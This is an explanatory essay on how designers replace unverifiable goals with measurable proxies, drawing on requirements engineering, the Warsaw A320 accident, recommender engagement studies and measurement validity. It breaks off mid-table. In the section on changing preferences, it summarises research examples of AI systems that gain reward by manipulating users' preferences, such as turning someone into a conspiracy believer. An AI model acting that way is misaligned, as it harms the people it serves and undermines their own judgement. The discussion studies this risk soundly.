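# Replacing unverifiable goals with measurable proxies in AI system design

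## Why some goals cannot be verified

In AI system design, a proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. The practice is much older than AI. A school that wants educated pupils counts exam marks, and a company that wants loyal customers counts repeat purchases. The choice of proxy matters more in AI because a learning system adjusts its behaviour to whatever quantity its designers have chosen. Designers who use a proxy responsibly test it, promise no more than it can support, and write down what the promise leaves out. This work is necessary when no check available to them can establish whether the system has achieved the original goal.

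In *Gathering Requirements*, a chapter of the textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, Christian Kästner considers an online shop that recommends products and is required to rank highly those that many real customers like. The software cannot observe whether a customer likes a product. It has only a record of clicks, purchases and reviews, which can be misleading because a customer may click on a kettle by accident, buy it as a present, or hate it and never write a review.

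### The world and the machine

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, has a standard vocabulary for this gap. Michael Jackson developed much of it in the 1990s, partly with Pamela Zave. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) separates the machine, the programmed computer that developers build, from the environment, the part of the world where people will observe and judge the machine's effects. The two interact only through shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. In a lift, the state of a floor sensor is shared, but the departure of a passenger who has grown tired of waiting is not, because it produces no signal.

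Requirements concern the environment. Looking back on the joint work, Zave calls the environment the only thing that matters for requirements. The buyer of a lift wants the car to stop at the right floor, but the computer cannot directly read the car's position. It can still bring the car there because the lift's physical properties are dependable. In Jackson's example, the sensor at a floor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that starts the motor, waits for the sensor and then stops the motor will therefore park the car a quarter of an inch below the floor.

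Jackson then adds a requirement that looks just as reasonable. If a passenger asks for a floor but gets out earlier, the lift should cancel the request. This is easy to write formally, but no program can achieve it with ordinary lift equipment, because the buttons and sensors don't identify who pressed what or who got out. The shop's requirement is more like this one than the one about the parked car.

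Kästner uses four kinds of statement. One is a requirement, a goal written as a statement about the world, and the other three connect it to a running program. The shop's column shows the simplest design one could try.

| Statement | What it describes | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement (REQ) | A state of the world that the system must help bring about | Products that many customers like appear near the top |
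| Environment assumption (ASM) | How things in the world relate to the software's inputs and outputs | Products with high average ratings are the ones many customers like |
| Specification (SPEC) | The outputs that the software must produce from its inputs | List products in descending order of average rating |
| Implementation (IMPL) | What the program actually does | The ranking code, bugs included |

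Two conditions tie them together:

ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ

IMPL ⊨ SPEC

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means "entails", which is to say that the statement to its right is true whenever everything to its left is true. The upper line means that the requirement holds in any world where the assumptions hold and the machine behaves as specified. The lower line means that the specification allows everything the program does.

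Jackson writes the upper condition as E, S ⊢ R, where E is the set of claims about the environment and ⊢ means that R can be deduced from E and S. He insists on deduction. A bare "if E and S, then R" would be another claim about the environment and would need its own evidence, whereas a deduction needs no knowledge of the environment beyond E. Van Lamsweerde adds in *From Worlds to Machines* that the statements must be consistent with each other. Otherwise the condition would be worthless, because contradictory assumptions entail every requirement.

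*A reference model for requirements engineering*, course material by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), uses a traffic light as an example. The specification is that crossing directions never show green together, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. The requirement follows from the specification only if we also assume that drivers obey the law and cars work properly. When such a deduction fails, the material gives three possible faults: the requirement is wrong or unreasonable, the system does too little, or the designers have assumed too little about the environment. The last is by far the easiest to fix on paper, because a designer can always write a stronger assumption, and the deduction then goes through whether or not the assumption is true.

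### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw in heavy rain, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died. Kästner cites the accident as a classic example of a false assumption.

An aircraft must not engage its thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust against the direction of travel, while it is in the air. The software had no input for whether the plane was in the air, so the designers used the load on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels instead. In Kästner's account, the software treated the plane as on the ground if each main landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels turned faster than 72 knots, and otherwise blocked the reversers. For several seconds after touchdown, neither condition held because wind kept the load off one gear and the wheels slid on the water instead of turning.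 The software therefore blocked the reversers, as its specification required, even though the plane was on the ground.

The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives a more complicated account. The either-or rule governed the ground spoilers, panels on the wings that help to slow the plane after landing. The reversers had a stricter rule, which required compressed shock absorbers on both main gears regardless of wheel speed. Sliding wheels can therefore help to explain the late spoilers but not the late reversers. The plane came in banked to the right against a crosswind, and so fast that its wings still carried part of its weight. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers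 started to work only then, and the wheel brakes about four seconds after that. The crew could not override the lock.

The commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, including the decision to land with excessive speed and tailwind when they could still have gone around. It treated the braking logic as a design feature that limited what the crew could do. RVS's *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, a summary by a research group at Bielefeld University, cites a later causal analysis by Michael Höhl and Peter Ladkin, which found fundamental factors that the official text mentions but omits from its list of causes. The accident is therefore weak evidence that a bad proxy is enough to wreck an aircraft, but it strongly supports the narrower point that a program can follow its specification exactly while the proxy fails to match the fact it stands for.

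Nobody engaged the reversers in the air, so the system met the safety rule as Kästner words it. It failed to meet the companion requirement that the reversers be available once the plane is on the runway. Both requirements relied on the same proxy for "on the ground". Designers who require a heavy load before the system treats the plane as landed protect against reverse thrust in flight, but they also delay the reversers after touchdown.

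Jackson gives a second case, from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicator showed an open valve as shut. The indicator tracked the current in the magnet that moved the valve, so it did not measure the valve's actual position.

### Verification and validation

Engineers call the two checks that went differently in Warsaw verification and validation. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether that specification is the right one. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, divides each into two parts. Verification covers whether the program satisfies the specification, and whether the specification satisfies the requirements if the stated properties of the environment hold. Validation covers whether the developers have found all the relevant requirements, and whether they have found and understood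 all the relevant properties of the environment.

Under this division, both formulas above belong to verification. A team could prove both and still lose an aircraft, because proving them does not establish that ASM is true.

Easterbrook regards verification, which checks a program against its specification, as entirely objective and perhaps open to automation, provided the specification is precise and the program and computer are fully known. Validation, by contrast, needs people who know the domain, in this case someone who knows how a plane behaves on a wet runway in a crosswind. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research on the subject, likewise finds that validation depends heavily on such knowledge. Kästner observes that software engineers concentrate on implementation mistakes, which they have many tools to test for, although wrong assumptions seem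 the more pressing problem in most discussions of safety, security and fairness.

In machine learning, the assumptions also enter through the training data, which come from the world by the same imperfect channels as any other input. If the shop trains its ranking model on reviews, a false belief about reviews distorts both what the model learns and the data it later uses to rank.

### Monitoring and control

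*Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2002) turned the complaint that "the software has no input for it" into an exact test. An agent here is any active part of a system, such as a program, a sensor or a pilot, and each agent monitors some quantities and controls others. Designers may make an agent responsible for a goal only if the agent can realise it, which requires being able to monitor the quantities the goal depends on and control the quantities the goal constrains.

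The formal definition asks for some way of behaving under which

RUN(ag) = HIST(G)

Here RUN(ag) is the set of all courses of events that agent *ag* can produce by behaving in that way, and HIST(G) is the set of all courses of events that goal *G* permits. The two sets must be equal, so it is not enough for the agent to produce only some of the permitted courses of events. Suppose a controller must switch on a mine's pump whenever the water is high, but has no reading of the water level. It could comply by running the pump continuously. Letier and van Lamsweerde do not accept this solution, because the goal also permits the pump to be off while the water is low. A controller could similarly obey the rule against reverse thrust in the air by never engaging the reversers.

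They prove that an agent cannot realise a goal exactly when at least one of five conditions holds:

- The goal depends on something the agent cannot monitor.
- The goal constrains something the agent cannot control.
- The goal makes present action depend on future events.
- Circumstances outside the agent's control can make the goal impossible.
- The goal sets no deadline, so that the agent can put it off indefinitely without ever having broken it.

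Their treatment of the runway shows what designers do when a reading is missing. The goal is to enable reverse thrust when the plane is moving on the runway, and the autopilot cannot monitor that. So the designers write a new goal, to enable reverse thrust when the wheels are turning, and add the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. The autopilot cannot monitor the wheels directly either, so they repeat the move with a pulse from a sensor:

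MovingOnRunway ⇔ WheelsTurning ⇔ WheelsPulseOn

Each ⇔ ("if and only if") is an accuracy assumption, a claim that the measurable thing is close enough to what it stands for. Designers can make the wheel sensor responsible for the link on the right, but no component is responsible for the link on the left, which is a claim about tyres and runways. Letier and van Lamsweerde note that this claim is too strong, because a plane can aquaplane.

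A shop may want to rank products by whether customers like them, but its ranking software does not monitor that. The software's designers therefore cannot make it responsible for meeting this goal, though they can make it responsible for ranking products by their ratings.

### Six reasons a goal resists checking

A goal is unverifiable if, when someone needs to know, no check can establish that it has been achieved. Many such goals are unverifiable because they are not monitorable, but this does not explain every case, because the test for monitorability assumes that the goal is already written in well-defined quantities. There are at least six reasons a goal can be unverifiable, and several can apply to the same goal.

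Some goals cannot be verified because they depend on facts that cannot be observed. Van Lamsweerde's example is a car that should release its handbrake when the driver wants to start. No sensor can detect what the driver wants, so the designers infer it from the accelerator pedal being pressed, which they infer in turn from a rise in engine speed. On a hot day, the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, and the brake releases even though the driver does not want to start. A better instrument, such as the button or spoken command van Lamsweerde suggests, can shorten this chain of inferences, but the driver's wish must still be inferred from the command.

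Other facts become known too late to use. Suppose the shop wants customers to be glad of a kettle two years after buying it. It has to rank kettles today, before it can find out whether they will be. Jackson, in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, excludes this kind of dependence on the future from specifications. The shop can use how earlier buyers felt about earlier kettles, but it must then assume that the new buyers and kettles resemble the earlier ones.

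Waiting does not make a counterfactual goal verifiable. The shop may want to show each customer the product they would have liked best. To check whether it did, it would have to know how the customer would have felt about all the products they never bought. An experiment that shows different rankings to randomly chosen groups can estimate which ranking does better on average, by whatever measure the shop has. It cannot show which ranking would have been better for a particular customer, because no customer can make the same visit under both rankings.

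A goal can also be vague, and more data may not fix that. Jackson's example is the word "flight" in an airline's software, which leaves unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as a flight and whether two planes can fly one flight. He advises choosing basic terms that people can recognise reliably, writing a recognition rule for each, and defining all other terms from them. Planes, take-offs and landings can be recognised reliably, so he uses them to define a "trip" as a take-off and the next landing of the same plane. He concedes that recognition rules are never perfect, but asks that they be good enough for the world in which the system will run.

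Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* that no formalism is enough to settle what "safe" means. They begin with the puzzle of the heap: if someone removes sand one grain at a time, at which grain does the heap stop being a heap? Philosophers have given three kinds of answer. Epistemicists hold that an exact number exists but people don't know it. Ontic incomparabilists hold that even complete knowledge of the universe would not favour one cut-off over the next. Semantic indeterminists hold that the cut-off lies wherever a community of speakers agrees to put it, and that another community may put it elsewhere.

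Each answer leads designers to seek a different kind of feedback. If the boundary exists but is unknown, they should observe people's behaviour to learn more about their preferences. If there is no such boundary, the people affected need the power to refuse a specification. If the boundary is a matter of agreement, designers should check whether outcomes are equitable by the standards of the community concerned. A designer who models "safe" as an unknown quantity to estimate from data has therefore already sided with the epistemicists, and the mathematics does not justify that choice. Dobbe and colleagues add that any formal set-up leaves something out, settles questions at the outset that ought to stay open, and poorly represents the range of values across peoples and cultures. They conclude that developers have to deliberate with the people affected throughout development.

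This argument is philosophical, not based on experiments, and it does not undermine Jackson's method where little depends on the exact boundary. An airline, for example, can decide what counts as a trip. The argument matters when someone is harmed by where the boundary is drawn. "Liked by many customers" falls between these cases. The shop can define "liked" precisely as four stars, but sellers gain or lose by that definition, and its precision is no evidence that customers mean the same thing.

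Disputed goals differ from vague ones because everyone involved may have a clear standard. One customer may like a kettle because it is cheap, while another dislikes it because it will not last. An average of three stars describes neither opinion, and no further data will reveal whose standard should count for more. Dobbe and colleagues take from the philosopher Ruth Chang the idea of options that are "on a par", meaning comparable in importance, though neither is better and they are not equal. Chang was writing about one person's choices. Dobbe and colleagues argue that such a choice becomes political when it involves groups with different interests and unequal power.

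Finally, the system may change what it has to get right. Jackson notes that a new machine almost always alters its environment, and that its effects on traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. The assumptions therefore have to hold in the world after installation, which nobody has yet seen. In Kästner's shop, products that rank highly early on get the most purchases and reviews, which keep them ranked highly. The effects of past rankings are then mistaken for customers' preferences.

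### What the shop takes for granted

If the shop ranks products by their reviews, the step from "highly rated" to "liked by many customers" needs four assumptions, all of which Kästner's discussion brings out:

- Reviews are honest. They give the real opinions of people who bought the product. Fake reviews break this assumption, and so does review bombing, in which a crowd floods a product with bad ratings.
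- Reviews are representative. The customers who write them have much the same opinions as the customers who stay silent.
- Reviews are current. An opinion from two years ago still holds today.
- The ranking does not shape the reviews. A product's position in the list has no influence on which products collect ratings, or how many.

Deducing the requirement from the specification depends on all four assumptions, and the shop's records do little to confirm them. The shop cannot observe whether reviewers are honest, just as it cannot observe whether they like a product. It can compare customers who write reviews with those who only buy, by account age or money spent, but it doesn't have the opinions of those who only buy. It has the date of every review but no record of when tastes changed. To test the last assumption, it would need to know the counterfactual: what reviews a top-ranked kettle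 would have received if it had been ranked fortieth. Replacing liking with ratings therefore gives the shop a specification it can check, but moves much of what it could not check into the assumptions. Kästner accepts that the original requirement may be too general to be realistic, and that the shop may have to settle for a weaker one.

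## What "true customer preference" could mean

The shop cannot observe what customers like, and better data than clicks and ratings may not reveal a single "true preference", because the word "preference" has several meanings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a preference is formally only an ordering of two options. People use the word for a disposition to choose one of them, for liking one more, and for a considered judgement that one is better. These can favour different options for the same customer, who might buy the cheapest kettle, tell a survey that she wants one that lasts, and pick a third if she saw the repair records.

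### Revealed, stated and reflective preference

A revealed preference is what a person's choices show. The shop can observe clicks, purchases and returns cheaply and in bulk. It cannot observe why a customer made a choice. To infer a preference from a choice, it also needs a model of how people choose. Machine learning researchers most often use one called Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

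Here P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c, E[U(c)] is the utility she expects from it, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the best option. For two kettles A and B, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(β(U(A) − U(B))), so the record of choices fixes only the product of β and the difference in utility. A careful customer who slightly prefers A can leave the same record as a careless one who strongly prefers it. If β can be negative, a customer who prefers B but reliably picks the worse kettle can leave that record too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simple explanations does not rule out this last possibility. They propose assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which gives more weight to choices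 made after longer thought.

A stated preference is what a person says she wants. The shop can collect survey answers, star ratings and clicks on a "show me less" button, but it can't observe whether the customer would act on her answer at the checkout. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) write in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that economists have tended to trust choices over answers for this reason. Respondents may also say what they think the questioner wants to hear. Answers are also far scarcer than clicks, which makes them harder to predict and optimise.

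A reflective preference is what a person would endorse if she were well informed and had thought it over. Nobody can observe it directly, because it is counterfactual. The shop could show a customer the repair records, wait a week and ask her again, but her answer would only be another stated preference. The shop would also have to decide which facts to show her and how much thought was enough.

### Two selves and one record of behaviour

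*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest wants more and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will take it away. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

In their model, a user of an online platform has two selves and consumes a stream of items, such as posts or videos. The deliberate self gets an average value v̄ from each item while it is still interested, and after each item its interest continues with probability q. For each item, it also gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive self doesn't plan. Each item appeals to it with probability p, and when one does, the user automatically moves on to the next. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether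 to stay. The deliberate self also decides whether to visit the platform at all, taking the impulsive self's behavior into account.

A session therefore has two phases. The deliberate self is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v̄ − W from each. After that it wants to leave, but impulse carries the user through another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives the deliberate self nothing. Adding the phases gives the expected session length T, which is the platform's measure of engagement, and the expected welfare S, as the deliberate self judges it:

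E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second expression is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. The figures below use these formulas with v̄ = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Engagement E[T] | Welfare E[S] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Appeals more to impulse | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 | 7 |
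| Appeals mostly to impulse | 0.50 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |

All three changes raise engagement from 4 to 5, but only one makes the user better off. A platform that sees only session lengths cannot tell which change it has made. More detailed records of session length do not always help. In the model, session length depends on two independent waiting times, one governed by q and the other by p, and swapping the two probabilities leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. The last two rows differ only by this swap, so no amount of session-length data could distinguish them.

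If the platform starts from the top row and keeps raising p, engagement climbs to 12 items at p = 8/9, where welfare is zero. If the content then appeals slightly more to impulse, the user quits, and engagement falls from its peak to zero with no earlier decline.

Appealing to impulse can sometimes raise welfare. Suppose the more tempting content is also a little more valuable, so that v̄ = 3 + p. Welfare then rises from 8 to 9 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. Engagement can also be misleading when users have no impulsive self. A long series of instructional videos holds people longer than a short one that would have answered their question, and a shop with a poor search page gets more browsing.

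Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement gives nearly the best possible welfare if no content appeals much to impulse and all items have roughly equal value. A platform cannot tell from engagement data whether it meets these conditions, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest adding surveys. A platform could ask users how long they wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed.

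This is a theoretical model without data. The platform in it aims only to maximize users' welfare, so its failures do not come from greed. But the model assumes that the preferences of a user's deliberate self are the true ones, and someone who thinks an evening of idle browsing is worthwhile for its own sake could reject that premise.

### What Twitter's ranking showed people

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether what users choose on Twitter (now X) differs from what they say they want. Their preregistered study recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter would have shown each person, ranked using predictions of engagement, such as whether the user would reply or linger. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person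 followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

The effect sizes here come from the preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) and are in standard deviations (SD) of each outcome in the chronological timeline. Participants wanted the tweets in the engagement ranking only slightly more than those in the chronological one, by 0.06 SD, and wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so behaviour favoured it much more clearly than participants' answers did.

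The engagement ranking also chose tweets that readers rated as angrier, by 0.47 SD overall and by 0.75 SD among political tweets. Partisanship and hostility towards the other political side were each 0.24 SD higher, and readers felt 0.17 SD worse about that side. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. But readers reported more of every emotion measured, including both happiness and anger.

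The researchers then built a third timeline for each person by picking, from the same twenty or so tweets, the ten that person had most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking, and more happiness. The drawback was that the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side, and the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced it without showing people more tweets from their own side.

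This part of the study was exploratory, and the engagement ranking had chosen about half the tweets available for re-ranking. A platform with millions of tweets to choose from might find civil posts from the other political side that people would welcome. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the study captured each timeline at a single moment. The study is good evidence that users' answers and engagement differ, especially about politics, but it cannot show that the answers were closer to their true preferences because it had no third measure to compare them with.

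A later audit suggests that even "what people do" is too coarse a category. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 US users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values moderately well (average rank correlation 0.30). Among these posts, the ones the algorithm promoted tended to express values people rated lower (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

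People's likes and reposts tended to match their values, but their replies hardly did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. People sometimes reply to argue, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that the algorithm learns from these arguments and supplies more of them, but they have not tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. A shop would make a similar mistake if it counted a furious review as interest in the product.

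### Preferences that the system changes

So far we have assumed that customers' preferences stay fixed while the shop tries to infer them. But a ranking that people see every day can also change what they want, so even perfect knowledge of their preferences would not settle which ones count as true.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. If the assistant was trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction, soothing her worries about health might be easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well. Alice would end up content with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

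They formalise such cases by giving a person a changeable state of mind, θ, and a separate reward function R_θ for each state. A case is "normatively ambiguous" when no way of behaving is best under the reward functions of all the states the person could reach. Their simplest example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The present Bob never wants to see conspiracy content, even if he comes to believe it, while the converted Bob always wants to see it. The first exposure scores −100 because it is judged by the present Bob, and each later one scores +100 because it is judged by the converted Bob. A system that adds up scores as they arrive therefore gains by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

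"Satisfy Bob's preference" therefore doesn't say what the system should do. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to complete the instruction.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so manipulation can pay |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early views, or leave the later person miserable |
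| The person as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people develop better preferences, and can still reward influence |
| The person at each moment, with any influence on preferences forbidden | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Permits clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| One state of mind chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it |
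| Every state the person could reach, none of which may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

Click-maximising recommender systems that plan ahead come closest to the top row. Reflective preference belongs with the "correct" state of mind, but choosing that state does not remove the incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that helps him become a poet turns him into someone who rejects that ambition.

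These toy examples show that each rule can fail, but they don't indicate how often it would. In them, the rules fail even though the designers know every reward function exactly, so more data about customers would not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose wishes change.

### Whether preference is the right target

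Many economists and designers know that preferences are imperfect and still use them as a stand-in for welfare. According to *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), they reason that people become better off as they get what they prefer, so preference satisfaction can be used to judge a policy or a market. The approach is also mathematically convenient. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, a single utility function can represent them, which a computer can then try to maximise.

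Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that this function captures what people value. A utility function requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure life without political freedom may do neither. Li cites two experiments in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

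Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences from reasons, and a ranking discards them. If a customer picks a steel kettle over a plastic one, the shop doesn't learn whether she cares about taste, looks or waste, and each would lead her to a different coffee machine. People also adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so those who have never had much may come to want less.

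Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good general-purpose assistant, for example, would admit uncertainty about what its user wants and not pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. It would let the user's values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this when they train models on human comparisons, because the people comparing answers usually judge how well each one follows the instructions rather than saying what they want for themselves.

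The best defence of preference starts with narrow settings such as buying groceries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that people in these settings readily trade quality against cost, that a single score can represent the result, and that a system of limited scope may optimise that score. Ranking kettles looks like that kind of task. Agreed norms would also have to come from what people say and choose, so they raise the same measurement problems, along with the question of whose views count. Li warns that negotiating such norms depends on institutions that some communities lack, and could deepen existing inequalities.

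The best defense of norms is that nobody can apply the preference standard without one. Alice's preferences conflict, so designers who want to satisfy them must first decide which to count, and they cannot use the preferences themselves to decide. The concession about groceries also assumes a system that works within a narrow context. That assumption fails for a shopping assistant that advises the same customer for years and shapes her tastes.

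The defenders of preference have the stronger case for a shop that only ranks kettles, provided the shop says which preference it means. For example, it could aim to rank highly the products that most buyers would say they were glad to have bought if asked three months after delivery. This definition gives more weight to buyers' answers than to their clicks, and to their later judgements than to their earlier ones. It gives no weight to people who looked at a kettle and bought nothing. A seller or customer could object to any of these choices more easily than to a goal stated only as "true preference".

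## Choosing a proxy and testing whether it tracks the goal

The shop now has a definite goal, based on whether buyers are happy with a product three months after delivery, but no number to rank by. Software engineers have a procedure for finding one. It starts from the goal, and is more careful than using whatever the shop's database already holds, such as average star ratings.

### From a goal to a number

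Victor Basili and others developed the Goal-Question-Metric approach (GQM) in the flight software group at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. A team first states what it wants to learn, then writes questions whose answers would show whether it has reached that goal, and only then picks metrics to answer them. *GQM+Strategies* (Basili, Heidrich and colleagues, 2007) gives a template of five terms for stating the goal: object, purpose, focus, viewpoint and context. The shop's goal could be to analyse each product on sale (object) to decide its place in the list (purpose), with respect to satisfaction (focus), from the point of view of its buyers (viewpoint), among household goods three months after delivery (context). If the viewpoint were the seller's, the questions would be about repeat orders and profit.

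| Question | Metric |
|---|---|
| Are most buyers glad they bought the product? | Share of surveyed buyers who answer yes |
| Did they keep it? | Share of orders returned |
| Does it still work? | Warranty claims per hundred sold |
| Do buyers who answer the survey resemble those who don't? | Share of yes answers when staff phone buyers who ignored the survey |

In *The Goal/Question/Metric Method*, a handbook on the approach, the team defines metrics from the top down and interprets the data from the bottom up. The team also writes down what it expects to find before it collects any data. Basili and colleagues add an interpretation model to help people read the results. For the shop, this would settle in advance whether "most" means 51% or 75%, and what to conclude if buyers say they are glad but keep returning the product. GQM ties every metric to a question, but it can't guarantee that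 the metric answers it.

In *Setting and Measuring Goals*, another chapter of his textbook, Kästner splits a measurement into three parts: the measure itself, the data collection, and the operationalisation, meaning the way to compute the value from the data. He suggests describing all three precisely enough for a developer to prove to a judge that the team met its target, even if an independent party repeats the measurement. For the shop:

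- Measure: the share of a product's buyers who are glad, three months after delivery, that they bought it.
- Data collection: each week, the shop emails a random 5% of the buyers whose orders arrived three months earlier and asks, "Are you glad you bought this?"
- Operationalisation: divide the yes answers by all the answers from the past twelve months, and give no score to a product with fewer than 100 answers.

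The computation can change the result even when everyone agrees on the rest. Suppose the survey asked for star ratings, and every buyer of kettle A gave it four stars, while 70% of kettle B's buyers gave it five and the other 30% gave it two. Kettle B has the higher average, 4.1 stars to 4.0, but kettle A has the larger share of buyers who gave at least four stars, 100% to 70%. The shop's goal refers to "most buyers", so the share fits it better.

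The accuracy assumption can now be written out. Let G(p) be the true share of product p's buyers who are glad, and M(p) the share that the survey reports. The obvious assumption is that M(p) is close to G(p) for every product. A ranking needs only something weaker:

If G(p) > G(q) + δ, then M(p) > M(q)

Whenever the share of glad buyers is higher for product p than for product q by more than a tolerable margin δ, the survey must also rank p above q. A survey that overrates every product by ten points would pass, but one that overrates toys and not kettles might fail.

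The survey is always three months late, and many products sell too slowly to collect 100 answers. For these products, the shop might use early star ratings, R(p). It would then rely on ratings to track survey answers, M(p), and on survey answers to track what all the buyers think, G(p), a chain like the one for the aircraft's wheels. The shop can test the first link because it has both ratings and survey answers for older products, but it would need more than its own records to test the second.

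### Noise and systematic error

Kästner distinguishes the accuracy of a measurement process, which is how close its values are on average to the true one, from its precision, which is how consistently it gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate the difference with a person's height. Each reading with a ruler is the true height plus an error. If the errors average zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. If the ruler also adds a constant bias b, each reading is

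reading = h + b + ε

where h is the true height and ε is random noise. The mean then approaches h + b. Repetition exposes ε, because the readings differ from each other. It cannot expose b, because b is the same in every reading.

Suppose 70% of a kettle's buyers are happy with it, but unhappy buyers are twice as likely to answer the survey. Among those who answer, the happy share is 0.7 / (0.7 + 2 × 0.3), or about 54%. The standard error, the typical size of the random error, is five percentage points with 100 answers and half a point with 10,000, but the estimate would still be centered on 54% instead of 70%.

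Bias can also differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites which found that both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more. Anyone who used those profiles to compare men's and women's heights would overestimate the difference, however many profiles they read.

Precision is worth checking first because it is easy to check. Jacobs and Wallach call it reliability, and test it by asking whether similar inputs give similar outputs at different times. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness and 96 the following year, though teachers rarely change that much in a year. The British benefits system Universal Credit measured a claimant's income over a month that started on the date of the claim. If someone was paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April, the system could count both payments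 as one month's wage and cut the benefit. Jacobs and Wallach argue that its developers might have caught this by checking whether the starting date changed the result. A changing score is not always a fault, though, because the thing being measured may have changed. For example, a kettle's score should fall if the factory switches to a cheaper heating element.

Kästner says that to find a bias, people have to look for problems in the measurement process or somehow get the true value. The shop could phone a random sample of the buyers who didn't answer its email. If 80% of them are glad, compared with 54% of those who answered, the shop has found a bias that sending more emails would not have revealed.

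### Kinds of validity

Social scientists use the word "construct" for a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, socioeconomic status or satisfaction. Kästner recommends asking whether a new measure captures the intended concept (construct validity), helps to predict something people care about (predictive validity), and still works beyond the observations used to develop it (external validity). Jacobs and Wallach treat predictive validity as one of seven aspects of construct validity. The table lists their seven aspects and external validity, with example tests for the shop.

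| Kind of validity | What it asks | A test in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Read through the fifty highest and fifty lowest products |
| Content | Does the measure cover all of the concept and nothing else? | Ask buyers what made them glad, and compare that with the survey question |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same concept? | Compare it with long interviews |
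| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other concept? | See whether scores follow delivery speed more than they should |
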